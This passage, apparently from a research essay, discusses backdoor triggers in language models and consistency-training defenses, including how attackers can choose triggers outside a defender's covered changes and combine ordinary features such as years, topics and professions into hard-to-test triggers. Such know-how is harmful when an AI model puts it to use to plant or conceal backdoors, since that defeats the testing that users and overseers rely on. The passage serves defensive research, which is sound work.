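*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that anyone who adopts a consistency method implicitly chooses which changes to make and what has to stay the same. A defender against backdoors can't include every change, so any choice of changes involves a guess that the trigger is among them.

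The defender's guess about the trigger can be very rough. For example, a defender who covers every insertion of up to three words needs to guess only the trigger's form and length, not which of trillions of phrases the attacker chose. But an attacker who knows which changes are covered can choose a trigger outside them, such as a four-word phrase or a sentence structure. The defender can respond by covering more kinds of changes, but eventually these will include changes the model should respond to.

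A model loses very little by ignoring some kinds of differences in a prompt. Adding "BadMagic" to a question almost never changes the right answer, so a defender can try to make the model ignore all meaningless strings without deciding which ones are suspicious. Bouger and colleagues trained against a single trigger of this kind, and scores on general tests barely changed. Removing gibberish by correcting the whole prompt reduces performance more. In Ji and colleagues' tests, it lowered instruction-following scores by about 4 points on Vicuna, 5 on GPT-3.5 and 15 on Llama 2. Much of that loss probably comes from rewriting text that was already fine.

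The class still needs exceptions. Passwords, part numbers and variable names can look meaningless, and even "cf" is an abbreviation for "compare". A model that ignored every unfamiliar string would be of little use to a programmer.

Such a class would still make an attacker's task harder. If meaningless strings no longer work as triggers, the attacker has to use something that also occurs in ordinary prompts, so ordinary users may set off the planted behavior. Testers can also try every plausible year, but not every string of characters.

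An attacker can build a backdoor trigger by combining ordinary features. Ten years, 1,000 topics and 100 professions give a million combinations. A trigger that requires one specific combination would rarely appear by accident, and the model may need each of its three features to answer correctly.
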